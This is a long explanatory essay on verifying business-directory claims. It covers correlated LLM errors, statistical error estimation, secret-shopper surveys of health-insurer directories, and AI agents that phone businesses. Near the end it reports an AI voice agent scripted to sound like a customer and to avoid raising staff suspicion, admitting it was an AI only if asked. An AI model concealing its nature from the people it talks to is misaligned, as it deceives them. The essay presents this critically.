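Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

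Those were test questions, which models answer from what they learned in training. Models that search the web may also agree because they read the same directory. Seven set-ups gave VOYGR booking advice for a closed restaurant. If their answers had been independent, that agreement would have been strong evidence that the restaurant was open.

The low overlap Pitenin found between assistants' recommendations doesn't show that their errors are independent. ChatGPT and Perplexity may recommend different cafés and still give the same outdated phone number for a café they both recommend. Testing for independence would require checking both assistants' answers about the same businesses against the correct information.

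A second model is most useful when it reads different sources from the first. If one reads the directory and the other reads the plumber's own site, a match between them is stronger evidence than a match between two models that both read the directory. The log of pages each model opened is a better guide to whether their sources differed than the names of the companies that made the models.

### Estimating an error rate without the answers

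Disagreement can also yield an error rate. Suppose two directories each have the wrong status, open or closed, for 10 per cent of plumbers, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18 per cent

A user who doesn't know the error rate can estimate it from how often the two directories disagree. If they are equally accurate and disagree on 18 per cent of plumbers, each must be wrong on 10 per cent. An error rate of 90 per cent would produce the same amount of disagreement, so the user also has to assume that the directories are right more often than wrong.

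The estimate is too low if one directory copies from the other. If it copies half its entries, the two disagree about only 9 per cent of plumbers, and the same calculation gives an error rate of 4.7 per cent, although the true rate is still 10 per cent. If it copies every entry, the estimated error rate is zero.

Real directories aren't equally accurate, and they make more errors about closed businesses than about open ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for handling such differences. It was written with medical records in mind, where several doctors may assess the same patient differently. Applied to plumbers, the method starts with a rough guess at each plumber's true status, such as the majority view. It uses the guesses to estimate how often each directory lists closed plumbers as open and open plumbers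 as closed. It then uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps until the guesses and rates settle.

Hui and Walter showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate their error rates if both are applied to two populations. For example, the tests could be two directories, and the populations could be the plumbers in two towns. Each plumber is listed as open in both directories, open only in directory A, open only in directory B, or closed in both. The shares of plumbers in these four groups add up to 100 per cent, so each town gives three independent figures, and the two towns together give six.

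There are also six unknowns. Each directory has two error rates, one for open plumbers and one for closed ones, which makes four. The other two are the true share of closed plumbers in each town. Six figures can determine six unknowns, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The towns have different shares of closed plumbers. Otherwise, the second town adds no information.
- Each directory has the same error rates in both towns. A city and a village may not meet this condition, since small places get less attention online.
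- Among plumbers who have the same true status, an error in one directory doesn't make an error in the other more likely.

The last assumption is again independence, which is the hardest to defend for businesses. A plumber who retires quietly is likely to stay in both directories, while one whose bankruptcy makes the local paper may disappear from both. The directories therefore tend to miss the same closures, even if neither copied the other, and the method underestimates how many closed plumbers both still list.

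More directories make it possible to check the assumption. Four directories in one town supply 15 separate figures for nine unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal a problem. But several explanations can fit the data equally well and imply different error rates. A few phone calls would help more than a fifth directory in deciding which explanation is right.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

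Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reviews when nobody can check them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Each reviewer's payment depends on how well their report predicts another reviewer's report. Under the right conditions, a reviewer who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

Paying people just for agreeing would be a mistake. If 90 of 100 plumbers are open, two agents could answer "open" every time and always agree. Later versions of the method therefore subtract the agreement that would occur anyway, which they measure by comparing one agent's answer about one plumber with the other agent's answer about a different plumber.

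Suppose again that 90 of 100 plumbers are open. Two agents could earn the following scores, in percentage points:

| How the two agents answer | Agreement on the same plumber | Agreement on different plumbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always answer "open" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Each checks independently and is right 95% of the time | 90.5% | 75.9% | 14.6 |
| Both copy a directory that is right 95% of the time | 100% | 75.9% | 24.1 |

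The subtraction corrects for the lazy agents in the top row. But the two agents that copy the same directory agree even when they are wrong, so they score higher than the two that did their own checking.

Researchers have begun to use peer prediction on language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen score a model's answer by how much it helps predict other models' answers, so they need no answer key. This could help detect a model that makes things up, since an invented answer is unlikely to help predict what other models will answer. It would probably help much less with outdated facts, because an old phone number that appears in every directory predicts the other models' answers very well.

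### Counting the plumbers who are missing

All the methods so far are for checking entries that somebody has already found. Capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, can also estimate how many businesses a set of lists has missed.

Suppose one directory lists 30 plumbers in the town, another lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second directory contains 18 of the first one's 30 plumbers, or 60 per cent. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 24 plumbers are 60 per cent of all the plumbers in town. In general, with n1 businesses on one list, n2 on the other and m on both, the estimated total is:

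N = n1 × n2 ÷ m = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

The two lists contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different plumbers, so about four are missing from both.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a plumber more likely to be on the other. Copying breaks this assumption. So does prominence, because a firm with a busy website and 300 reviews will be on most lists. Both make the overlap too large, which makes the estimate too small. If 22 plumbers were on both lists, the estimate would fall to about 33, and the 32 different plumbers on the lists would look almost complete.

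Two runs of one agent are especially poor lists for this purpose. If each run names five cafés and three are the same, as was typical for Gemini in Bali, the formula gives 5 × 5 ÷ 3, or about eight cafés. Pitenin had found 4,776 venues in the area, though his questions were narrower than "name every café". The runs overlapped because Gemini kept naming the same few venues.

Missed name matches push the estimate the other way. If "J. Smith & Son" and "Smith Plumbing" are the same firm and nobody notices, the measured overlap is too small and the estimated total is too large.

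Pitenin ran into this when he used the method to test his own list. He compared his 4,776 venues with an open database from Foursquare, a company that collects data on places. After he removed duplicates and kept only entries refreshed since 2024, Foursquare had 3,516 places to eat or drink in the same areas. Strict name matching missed many venues that were on both lists. He therefore examined 120 of the unmatched Foursquare entries by hand, and found that 33 per cent were on his list after all. With that correction, the overlap was about 1,789:

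4,776 × 3,516 ÷ 1,789 ≈ 9,400

By this estimate, his list covered only about half of the places that sell food or drink. The estimate depends heavily on the correction. If he applied the 33 per cent to all the unmatched entries, strict matching had found an overlap of fewer than 950, and the estimated total without the correction would have been around 18,000. The counts of unmatched names elsewhere in the study are also doubtful. PPC Land noticed that one chart's breakdown of the names the assistants gave adds up to 2,860, although the study puts the total at 2,452.

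Pitenin considers 9,400 too high. His corrected matching probably still missed some pairs, and a recently refreshed Foursquare entry may describe a place that has closed. Many of the Foursquare-only entries were food stalls, bars inside hotels, places on the edge of the area or misspelt names, and one was a cooking school. Most of these aren't what a tourist means by a restaurant. But well-known venues are likely to be on both lists, which would make the estimate too low, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

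He also used the assistants' answers to test his list. Across all stages of the study, 87.8 per cent of 16,447 mentions matched a venue on it, and the assistants never named the small food stalls that only Foursquare had. This suggests that the list covers most of the venues an assistant can recommend. It is much weaker evidence that the list covers most of the venues that exist, because the list was based on Google's listings, which were also one of the assistants' main sources.

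A plumber who gets work only by word of mouth, with no website, map profile or directory entry, would be missing from both lists in the example above. The formula can allow for plumbers the lists missed by chance, but its estimate of 40 doesn't include those who could not have appeared on either list.

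## Which records and which people can settle a claim

If every directory missed a plumber's retirement, comparing directories won't reveal it. The user needs the primary source for the claim, and that source differs from column to column.

| Claim | Source with authority | What that source can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Still trading | The business, by phone or in person | That it will still be trading next month |
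| Phone number | The business, if the caller has another way to recognise it | That the number will stay the same |
| Hours | The business | That somebody will be there at those times |
| Call-out fee | The business, preferably in writing | What the whole job will cost |
| Emergency service | The business | That a plumber is free tonight |
| Licence | The licensing board | That the work is good, or that the licence holder is the person who comes |
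| Legal existence | The company register | That the company does any business |
| Safe premises | An inspection report or closure order | The state of the premises on any other date |
| Address | A visit | Prices, licence, or what happens on other days |

The first six rows cover the same facts as the columns of the plumber table. The last three cover facts that people sometimes take as proof of one of those six, or that matter more for a café than for a plumber.

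### What a business can settle about itself

Nobody knows better than a plumber what he currently offers, because he sets his own prices and hours and decides whether to take emergency jobs. If he tells a customer that he charges £60 to come out, and she books on that basis, the fee for that job is £60 even if his website still lists £50. He may still change his mind tomorrow or fail to turn up.

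The licensing board decides whether a plumber is licensed, so its record is better evidence than his word. He may not have noticed that his licence expired, may think it covers work that it doesn't, or may lie to get the job. Asking him is still useful because he can give his licence number, which makes the board's record much easier to find. The name on the record has to match his, since he could give another plumber's number.

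A plumber's word is even weaker evidence of the quality of his work, because both good and bad plumbers will say they do a good job.

In 2023, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, posed as customers and called funeral homes to ask about prices. CBS News reports that one funeral home misstated a local health code, telling the caller that remains had to be embalmed. The funeral home could settle what it charged for embalming, but it had no authority over what the health code required, and it stood to earn money from the mistake.

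### What official records can settle

To check a licence, the user searches the board's register by licence number or, if the number isn't available, by the plumber's legal name. The record should match the plumber's name and town and show that the licence is current and covers the kind of work he does. If the search finds nothing, the claim is unsupported but could still be true, since the licence may be under another name or from another board.

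A company register is weak evidence of whether a business is trading. It shows that a company exists in law, but a company that has stopped trading can stay listed as "active" for years if somebody keeps filing its papers. A business that is still trading may also be missing from the register or listed there as dissolved. In the UK, a plumber who works as a sole trader doesn't have to register a company, so Companies House may have no record of him even if he has been mending boilers in the town for 20 years. A plumber who dissolves his company may carry on under a new one with the same van and phone number.

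An inspection record shows only what the inspector found on the day of the inspection. Suppose a hygiene inspector closes a café on Tuesday and lets it reopen on Friday. The closure order proves that the café was shut on Tuesday, but an agent that finds the order later and reports the café as closed would be wrong. A good report from last year may also be out of date, because the kitchen may have a new owner.

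Visiting in person can settle questions that no record can. The customer who walked into the Viridian Bookshop knew at once that Google's AI Overview was wrong about its closure. A visit can also expose a fake plumber if the address in his listing is a car park. But many real plumbers work from home, so a visitor who finds only a house can't tell whether the business is real. A locked door on a weekday morning doesn't show whether a plumber has retired or is out on a job.

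Official files can also contain a lot of information that no official has checked. *ACA Network Regulatory Filings Are Inaccurate, Poorly Match Provider Directories* (Haeder and Zhu, 2025) compares the lists that health insurers must file with the state of Pennsylvania with the insurers' own public directories. The state uses the lists to judge whether each insurer has enough doctors and therapists under contract. The researchers randomly selected 8,306 listings of mental health counsellors from the filings and couldn't find 1,649 of them (19.9 per cent) in the directories. The address and phone number fully matched for only 44 per cent of the 6,657 listings they did find, even though the same insurers had supplied both versions.

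The two versions could also largely agree on which counsellors they listed but differ on contact details, or the reverse. One insurer's directory contained 88 per cent of the counsellors on its filed list, but only 8 per cent of those had the same contact details in both places. Another's contained 47 per cent, and the contact details matched for 82 per cent of those.

In *Merkley, Wyden Probe CMS for Answers Surrounding the Disastrous Roll Out*, a press release from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, Merkley and Senator Ron Wyden complain of similar faults in a federal directory of Medicare Advantage doctors. Medicare Advantage consists of the private insurance plans within Medicare, the US public health programme mainly for people over 65. The senators call the directory's entries erroneous, conflicting and duplicative. They are criticising the agency that launched it, and their claim is an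 accusation rather than a count like Haeder and Zhu's.

It therefore matters who supplied each part of an official record. The licensing board decides whether a plumber's licence is valid, but the phone number in the same record is probably the one he put on his application, perhaps years ago.

### How to make the call

A call is usually the quickest form of direct contact with a business, but a careless one can confirm a false claim.

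The caller should first find the plumber's number without using the agent's table or the pages it cites. It may be on the licence record, an old invoice, the side of his van, or his website if the caller finds the site independently. If a fraudster planted the number in the table, the person who answers it will confirm the rest of the row. A plumber reached on an independent number can say whether the one in the table is his. If there is no independent number, the caller can ring the one in the table and ask for a licence number or address to check against another record.

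The caller should let whoever answers name the firm first, and should avoid leading questions. A busy person who hears "you're open on Sundays, aren't you?" can easily say yes without thinking.

| Claim in the table | Question that suggests the answer | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Open on Sundays | "You're open on Sundays, aren't you?" | "Which days do you work?" |
| Call-out fee of £60 | "Is it still £60?" | "What do you charge to come out, before any repair?" |
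| Takes emergency jobs | "Do you do emergencies?" | "If a pipe burst at two in the morning, could I get you?" |
| Licensed | "Are you licensed?" | "What's your licence number, and whose name is it in?" |

A caller who asks about a price also needs to ask what else will be on the bill. ICCFA, a trade association for funeral and cemetery businesses, notes in its summary of the FTC calls that many funeral homes disclosed fees for death certificates, flowers or permits only when the caller asked specifically. With a plumber, the extras might be tax, parking or a weekend rate.

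Many calls go unanswered, so the caller should decide before the first call when and how many times to try again. The FTC tried up to three times to reach each of 278 funeral providers between 9am and 5pm, and up to three more times outside those hours. During business hours, about 30 per cent of providers required several calls or a wait for a return call, and 21 never gave a price. After hours, the share rose to nearly 70 per cent, and 73 never gave a price.

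If a failed first call had been pure bad luck, with a 30 per cent chance of failure each time, three attempts would have left far fewer providers without a price:

0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 278 ≈ 8 providers

The real number was 21, so some providers were probably hard to reach or unwilling to answer even after repeated calls. US law requires funeral homes to give prices by phone, yet refusal was the most common violation in the calls, according to the FTC. Plumbers usually have no such duty. They may also be out on jobs all day, so at least one attempt should be in the early evening.

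Non-response is a contact attempt that yields no usable answer. It is a result in its own right, and the caller should record it separately for each claim. Suppose the caller rings the number in the agent's table and can recognise the firm from its licence number or address. The verdicts for three of the six claims would be:

| What happens | Phone number | Still trading | Call-out fee |
|---|---|---|---|
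| The plumber answers and gives the fee in the table | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| He gives a different fee | Confirmed | Confirmed | Contradicted |
| He won't quote by phone | Confirmed | Confirmed | Unsupported |
| He is fully booked and hangs up | Confirmed | Confirmed | Unsupported |
| A stranger answers | Contradicted | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The line is disconnected | Contradicted | Unsupported | Unsupported |
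| A recorded greeting names the firm | Confirmed | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Nobody answers after every planned attempt | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A plumber's recorded greeting confirms only that the number is his, because the greeting can keep playing after he has closed the business. A disconnected line is evidence that he has closed, but he may have changed his number.

Finally, the caller writes down the date and time, the number dialled and where it came from, who answered, and the answer, as close to word for word as possible. An entry might read: "7 October 2026, 17.40, number from licence record. Owner. 'Sixty to come out, eighty at weekends, plus VAT.'" Later readers need to know who answered because the owner's answer deserves more weight than one from an apprentice or an answering service. The wording matters too, since "£60" alone would leave out the weekend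 rate and the tax.

### What researchers found when they rang health providers

The best-studied listings are the directories of American health insurers. They list the doctors and therapists who are "in network", meaning that they have a contract with the insurer, so patients usually pay less to see them. Regulators and researchers check these directories with secret-shopper surveys, in which callers pose as patients or their relatives.

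In 2023, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee called 120 mental health listings from 12 Medicare Advantage plans. Rahim writes in *Addressing Ghost Networks in Mental Health Care* that they could make an appointment in 18 per cent of cases, or about 22 calls. She describes the other listings, over 80 per cent, as providers who were unreachable, out of network or not accepting new patients. Axios (2023) reported that more than 80 per cent were "unreachable". That is a different claim, because a therapist who answers the phone and says she is full can be reached, and her listing may be correct in every detail.

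The usual term for such directories, "ghost network", adds to this confusion. Meridith Seife, a deputy regional inspector general at the US health department, defined it for Cronkite News (2025) as a directory of providers who are largely unreachable, out of network or not accepting new patients. Her office had just found that private plans in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) listed more mental health providers than their customers could use. The three problems have the same result for a patient who needs a therapist this week, but only one or two of them count as errors when somebody is checking a table.

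ProPublica describes two more surveys that combine different problems into one figure. The New York attorney general's office called hundreds of mental health providers and reported that 86 per cent were unreachable, out of network or not taking new patients. In Arizona, regulators called 580 providers from five insurers' directories, and 37 per cent of the calls didn't lead to an appointment. These figures don't show whether Arizona's rate was lower because its directories were more accurate or because its therapists had more openings. Arizona's regulators had chosen providers listed as accepting new patients, so a refusal contradicted that part of the listing, but not the phone number or address.

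Other surveys have the same limit. Rahim recounts that The Seattle Times called 400 mental health providers in Washington State and got 32 offers of an appointment (8 per cent). Some calls failed because the listing was false, with a wrong number or a person who had left the practice. Others failed because the clinician, though real, now ran an organisation and no longer saw patients.

Haeder and Zhu's Pennsylvania survey makes it possible to separate these outcomes. After comparing the state's files with the public directories, their assistants called the 6,657 counsellors who appeared in both. They checked the phone number, the specialty and whether the counsellor was in network, and asked for an appointment only if all three were right. Combining their counts gives this breakdown:

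| Outcome | Listings | Share of all 8,306 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the insurer's own directory | 1,649 | 19.9% |
| Called, but nothing verified | 4,505 | 54.2% |
| At least one error | 1,404 | 16.9% |
| No error found, but no appointment | 427 | 5.1% |
| No error found, and an appointment | 321 | 3.9% |

A headline could truthfully report that callers got an appointment from 4 per cent of the listings. It could also report an error rate of 65.2 per cent, which is the figure the researchers emphasise. It comes from the 2,152 listings their callers could verify:

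1,404 ÷ 2,152 = 65.2 per cent

For the other 4,505, the callers reached no person, waited on hold for more than five minutes, or spoke to an office that declined to answer. The error rate among the 6,657 could therefore be anywhere from 21.1 per cent, if all 4,505 of those listings were right, to 88.8 per cent, if all were wrong.

The verified listings may also be a skewed sample. Callers could classify a disconnected number as wrong after one call, but a correct number that nobody answered stayed unverified. Suppose 20 of 100 plumbers have disconnected numbers and the other 80 have correct ones, but half of those 80 never answer. The caller can verify 60 numbers and finds 20 of them wrong, an error rate of 33 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. But some of the unanswered numbers in Pennsylvania may have belonged to retired therapists, which would make the figure of 65.2 per cent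 too low.

Wrong phone numbers were the most common error, at 56.6 per cent of verified listings. The counsellor was out of network in 7.8 per cent and had a different specialty in 6.4 per cent. These two figures are probably too low, because callers ended the conversation at the first error to avoid giving themselves away. A letting agent checking six facts about a plumber has no such reason to hang up, and would learn more by checking all six.

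An accurate listing didn't guarantee an appointment. Of the 748 counsellors with no detected error, 321 (43 per cent) offered an appointment, after an average wait of 33 days. The plumber table has the same limitation. A firm may be correctly listed as "Takes emergency jobs" when its only plumber is already out on another job.

### Whether anyone corrects the errors

Since 2022, the federal No Surprises Act has required US insurers to verify and update their directories at least every 90 days. Haeder and Zhu tested the law's effect by rechecking listings found to be wrong in earlier calls. They rechecked 1,802 listings after an average of about 540 days in *Persistence of Provider Directory Inaccuracies After the No Surprises Act* (2024), and 5,170 after 117 to 280 days in *Inaccuracies in provider directories persist for long periods of time* (2024).

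| What the callers found | 5,170 listings, after 117–280 days | 1,802 listings, after about 540 days |
|---|---|---|
| Still wrong | 44.8% | 40.3% |
| Removed from the directory | 19.0% | 25.0% |
| Now correct | 11.6% | 13.3% |
| Not verified | 24.6% | 21.4% |

BenefitsPRO (2024), a trade publication, reported that 62 per cent of the older group and 69 per cent of the newer one were "still wrong". Those figures match the sums of the first and last rows (40.3 + 21.4 and 44.8 + 24.6), so they appear to include every unanswered call as an error.

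Even without that addition, two in five listings still contained an error long after the law's 90 days had passed. Callers stopped at the first inaccuracy both times, so the error may not have been the same one, but a patient would have been no better off.

Errors became only a little less common with time. In the larger study, each additional 100 days lowered the chance of finding an error by about 4.5 percentage points. Comparing the two studies suggests even slower progress, because the share still wrong was only 4.5 points lower after almost another year. That comparison is rough because the studies covered different specialties and insurers.

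Insurers sent their lists to a regulator under a legal deadline and still left many errors in them. A directory of plumbers usually has no deadline, so anyone who reports a wrong number to one should check the entry again a few months later before relying on it.

Insurers say accurate lists are hard to maintain. According to ProPublica, their trade group, AHIP, has told lawmakers that companies contact providers to verify listings, and that errors would disappear faster if providers updated their own details. Some of the insurers quoted in *Medicaid managed care organizations' experiences with network adequacy* describe small teams checking entries by hand while providers move or change practice. CAQH, a health-industry body, says insurers also blame a lack of standard formats.

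Providers told ProPublica that they stay on an insurer's list even after formally leaving its network, though the insurer should already know they have left. The errors are also hard to dismiss as a product of the callers' methods, because data that insurers collected themselves showed similar problems. San Diego's city attorney sued several insurers using such data, which put the error rates for their psychiatrist listings between 26 and 83 per cent in 2018 and 2019. The insurers denied the accusations.

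### When the person who answers is wrong

All these surveys treat the answer given on the phone as the truth. Yet in the FTC's calls, at least 37 of the 278 funeral providers (13.3 per cent) quoted different prices for the same services on different calls. Unless the price had changed between calls, at least one of each pair of quotes must have been wrong.

The method for estimating error from disagreement between two directories also works for two phone calls. If every provider had given two quotes, and mistakes were independent, an error rate of about 7 per cent per quote would produce that much disagreement:

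2 × 0.07 × 0.93 ≈ 13 per cent

The real rate could well be higher. Some providers never gave two quotes to compare, and an employee who has the wrong price in mind will repeat it on every call. Half of the providers also answered at least some questions with estimates or ranges, which are hard to score as right or wrong.

The prices a business gives by phone can also differ from those on its website. *Comparison of Hospital Online Price and Telephone Price for Shoppable Services* (Thomas, Flaherty and colleagues, 2023) compared the cash prices that 60 US hospitals published for childbirth and brain scans with the prices they gave callers. According to UTMB (2023), the University of Texas medical school Thomas attended, 47 per cent of the hospitals had no online price for childbirth and 10 per cent had none for the scan. Where both prices existed, they often differed. At 12 hospitals, the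 two prices for a brain scan were at least 50 per cent apart, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *Hospital Prices Online Are Not Aligned With Prices Offered via Telephone*.

Both prices came from the primary source, so a checker can't use its authority to choose between them. The study doesn't show which price the hospital would have charged.

Staff can also be wrong about which plans a doctor accepts. LAist's *Even well-intended laws can't protect us from inaccurate provider directories* explains that an insurer may run several plans, each with different doctors, and that doctors don't always know which plans they are in. A receptionist may therefore tell a caller "we don't take that plan" when the directory correctly lists the doctor as in network. The contract between the doctor and the insurer settles the question, but the receptionist may never have seen it.

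This is probably the best objection an insurer could make to a secret-shopper survey, but it explains little of the Pennsylvania result. If the receptionist had been wrong in all 167 cases where the caller heard that a counsellor was out of network, the error rate would fall from 65.2 per cent to no less than:

(1,404 − 167) ÷ 2,152 = 57.5 per cent

Most of the other errors were phone numbers, and a receptionist can hardly be mistaken about whether a counsellor's line is disconnected.

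Callers can change the answer by explaining why they are calling. The New York officials pretended to have depressed relatives or struggling teenagers, and the callers in the FTC and Pennsylvania surveys also posed as customers, so their results don't show what the same offices would have told callers who said they were auditors. A plumber who knows that his answer will appear in a published table might leave out the weekend surcharge or claim a night service he rarely provides. He might also look up the right fee more carefully. Some plumbers would assume it was a sales call and hang up.

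Posing as a customer avoids most of this, but it deceives people and takes up time that real customers need. The letting agent can often ask what any customer would ask without pretending, because he wants plumbers for his tenants.

He can also ask for the fee in writing. In the FTC calls, 67 funeral providers offered to email a price list, and ICCFA quotes FTC staff as finding that phone calls can be less reliable and less accurate than a copy of the list. The plumber could text the fee, the weekend rate and the tax in a minute, and both sides would be less likely to misremember them. If the plumber quotes £60 on Monday and his daughter quotes £80 on Thursday, the table should show both figures with their dates until one of them sends that text.

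## When the agent makes the phone call

Calling 40 plumbers takes a person about four hours. AI agents can now make these calls, so a table could contain the plumbers' own answers instead of details from web pages. But the user hasn't heard the conversations and has to rely on the agent's account of them.

### From the request to the report

*Have AI Get Prices* (Fisher, 2026) contains the transcript of a call that Google's AI made in January 2026 to a firm called Dream Team. The AI was calling for a customer who needed a leaking or burst outdoor pipe repaired within 48 hours. Fisher's agency helps businesses with their Google listings, so he gains if businesses worry about such calls.

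To start a price check like this one, the user searches for a service and fills in a form, and Google decides which businesses to call. When the feature launched in July 2025, a Google spokesperson said the AI chooses businesses by their ordinary local search rankings, according to Search Engine Journal. A plumber on the third page of results may therefore never get a call.

The agent dials, works through any phone menu and waits on hold. Some agents also look up the number. The Tom's Guide article *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you* describes how Muse, Meta's agent, chooses the business and finds its number without help. If Muse finds a number that a fraudster has planted, it will question the fraudster instead of the business.

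Google's caller told Dream Team that it was an automated service and that Google was monitoring and recording the call. It asked when the firm could come and roughly what the job would cost. Dream Team quoted a diagnostic fee of "typically" $69, or $39 for members, with a full estimate after an inspection. The caller repeated both fees before hanging up, which gave the firm a chance to correct a misheard number.

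After a call, software extracts the answer, usually from a transcript, and writes a summary. Fisher didn't publish the summary of the Dream Team call. If it gave the fee as $69, it would have left out both the members' rate and the word "typically".

| Step | What can go wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the businesses | The agent calls only firms that rank high in search | A list of the firms it called |
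| Finding the number | The number is old, or a fraudster planted it | The number dialled, compared with an independent record |
| Getting through | The agent gets stuck in a phone menu and reports the firm as closed | The transcript |
| Asking | It suggests the answer, or forgets to ask about tax and weekends | The transcript |
| Turning speech into text | "Fifteen" becomes "fifty" | The recording |
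| Extracting the answer | It takes the members' rate, or a joke, as the price | The transcript |
| Summarising | It drops a condition | The transcript |

The polling company Gallup has examined these steps for its own surveys. Marlar and Leon, in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, describe a system of five components, each of which can introduce errors. Such a system also has to interpret free speech, so it may treat identical answers from two people differently. If each component handled 98 per cent of answers correctly and their errors were independent, about 90 per cent of answers would come through intact:

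0.98^5 ≈ 90 per cent

The 98 per cent figure is only an illustration. Gallup has made more than half a million call attempts in seven languages, but Marlar and Leon give no error rates.

### What the user gets back

Google emails the user the results of its price checks. On its instructions page for customers, Google says that quotes typically take about 30 minutes and warns that AI responses may include mistakes. If Google can't reach the businesses, it emails recommendations for firms that may offer the service, so a business's appearance in the email doesn't prove that anyone there answered the phone. Google says on its page for businesses that it records these calls, but neither page offers the customer a recording or a transcript.

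Ask Maps, the AI chat in Google Maps, has begun to do something similar in the United States. Search Engine Journal reports that Ask Maps can look online for appointments with beauty, pet-care, car and home-repair businesses, phone the businesses for the customer, and show the openings in the chat. Google hasn't explained how Ask Maps chooses which businesses to call.

The user sees more with "Call for Me", an experimental feature for Pixel 11 phones that Google announced on September 24, 2026. Gemini calls from the user's own number, and The Indian Express reports that the user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point. Afterwards, Gemini sends a short notification of the result. Droid Life's *Your Pixel 11 and Gemini are Going to Make Calls for You* (2026) shows one for an order for an extra pizza. According to *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly,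 2026), the feature can ask about opening hours and get quotes for services, which would cover two columns of the plumber table. However, watching 40 live transcripts would take as long as making the 40 calls.

Meta opened Muse's phone calls to all paying subscribers in the United States, whose plans start at $20 a month, on November 12, 2026. Digital Trends' *Meta's Muse says it's AI*, citing an internal description from Meta, reports that Muse returns a transcript and a summary. When da Costa described the launch in *Muse Now Lets AI Make Phone Calls to U.S. Businesses*, Meta hadn't published a detailed account of the feature's limits or specified how many calls a subscription covers. A user with 40 plumbers to call can't tell in advance whether the basic plan is enough.

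The remaining service, Grok Bot, can also call a business for paying subscribers. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* cites an October 25 post in which Elon Musk said the bot sends back a summary of the conversation.

| Service | Who can use it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Google's price checks | People in most US states | An email or text with quotes |
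| Ask Maps | People in the United States, at first | Open appointments in the chat |
| Gemini's Call for Me | Some Pixel 11 owners in the United States with a paid plan | A live transcript, then a short summary |
| Muse | Paying subscribers in the United States | A transcript and a summary |
| Grok Bot | Paying subscribers | A summary |

None of these companies has clearly promised users a recording. Matt Schlicht, a Meta employee, posted audio of Muse calling a Volvo dealership. Infobae's *El asistente de IA de Meta ya hace llamadas a negocios* (2026) calls it a recording, but Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) describes it as a recreation. If it is a recreation, it isn't evidence of what the dealership said.

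### Three thousand calls about Guinness

Ireland's statistics office stopped tracking the price of a pint in 2011, so Matt Cortland, an American AI engineer, used a voice agent to collect prices by phone. Over St Patrick's weekend in March 2026, the agent, which he named Rachel, asked pubs across Ireland and Northern Ireland what they charged for a Guinness. He called the resulting price table the Guinndex.

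Angelo (2026), in *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders*, reports more than 3,000 calls, but nearly a third of them went unanswered. Cortland gave a fuller breakdown to Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel*:

| Stage | Pubs | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| On Cortland's list, from Google's map data | Over 5,200 | |
| Had a phone number and received a call | Over 3,000 | About 58% |
| Answered | 2,052 | About 68% |
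| Gave a price | Over 1,000 | About 49% |

He therefore got a price for about one in five of the pubs on his list. At the same rates, an agent that called 40 plumbers would reach 27 of them and learn the call-out fees of 13.

The calls cost Cortland about €200, or roughly 7 cents per call and 20 cents per price obtained, plus his own time. DeepFact's automated checker, which only reads documents, cost $1.16 per claim. A call about six facts would take longer than one about the price of a pint, but even if each call cost several times as much, calling 40 plumbers would cost only a few euros.

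Tech.eu gives an average price of €5.95 and a highest price of €10, while Angelo gives €6.01 and €11 on March 30. The index probably changed between the two articles, because Cortland's website lets anyone add or correct a price. Cortland told Angelo that one pub owner had cut his price by 40 cents and updated the entry himself. The later average may therefore mix answers from the phone calls with prices the public submitted. These changes wouldn't explain why Tech.eu's article puts the number of pubs charging €5 or less at 12 in one place and 19 in another.

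Rachel confirmed that it was an AI if asked, but didn't mention it otherwise. Only a handful of people seem to have noticed. Cortland had given Rachel a warm Northern Irish accent and a script that made it sound like a customer planning to come in for a drink. Pat Hayes, who owns a pub in Tipperary, learned only later that he had been talking to software.

Keeping staff from noticing that they were talking to an agent also made the prices less reliable. In early versions of the script, the agent repeated the price back, as Google's caller did with Dream Team, but this gave staff more time to grow suspicious. Cortland removed that step, which left the transcript as the only record of what the agent had heard. He then used Claude to extract the prices from the transcripts.

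Some answers would be hard for anyone to turn into a number. A bartender in Enniskillen quoted £25 for a pint, then offered Rachel one for £5 if it came to the bar. The cheapest pint in the index was €3, at a bar in Galway, and Tech.eu suggests the man who quoted it may have been joking. Even "five sixty" is ambiguous on an island with two currencies, and neither article explains how the index handles pounds. Other staff took the question seriously, including a kitchen worker in Cavan who never served at the bar but went to look up the price.

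Cortland calls the prices "verified", but his only evidence for each was a transcript of someone at the pub stating it. Fortune, which published Angelo's article, reviewed some of the transcripts. The transcripts are good evidence of what the staff said, but neither article reports that anyone compared a price with a receipt or the list behind the bar. The Guinndex shows that an agent can collect a thousand prices in a weekend, but not how many were right.

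### What a recording adds

An AI agent can reach a plumber directly by phone, but "I called and he charges £60" is still the agent's own account of its work, like "I verified this" in a written report.

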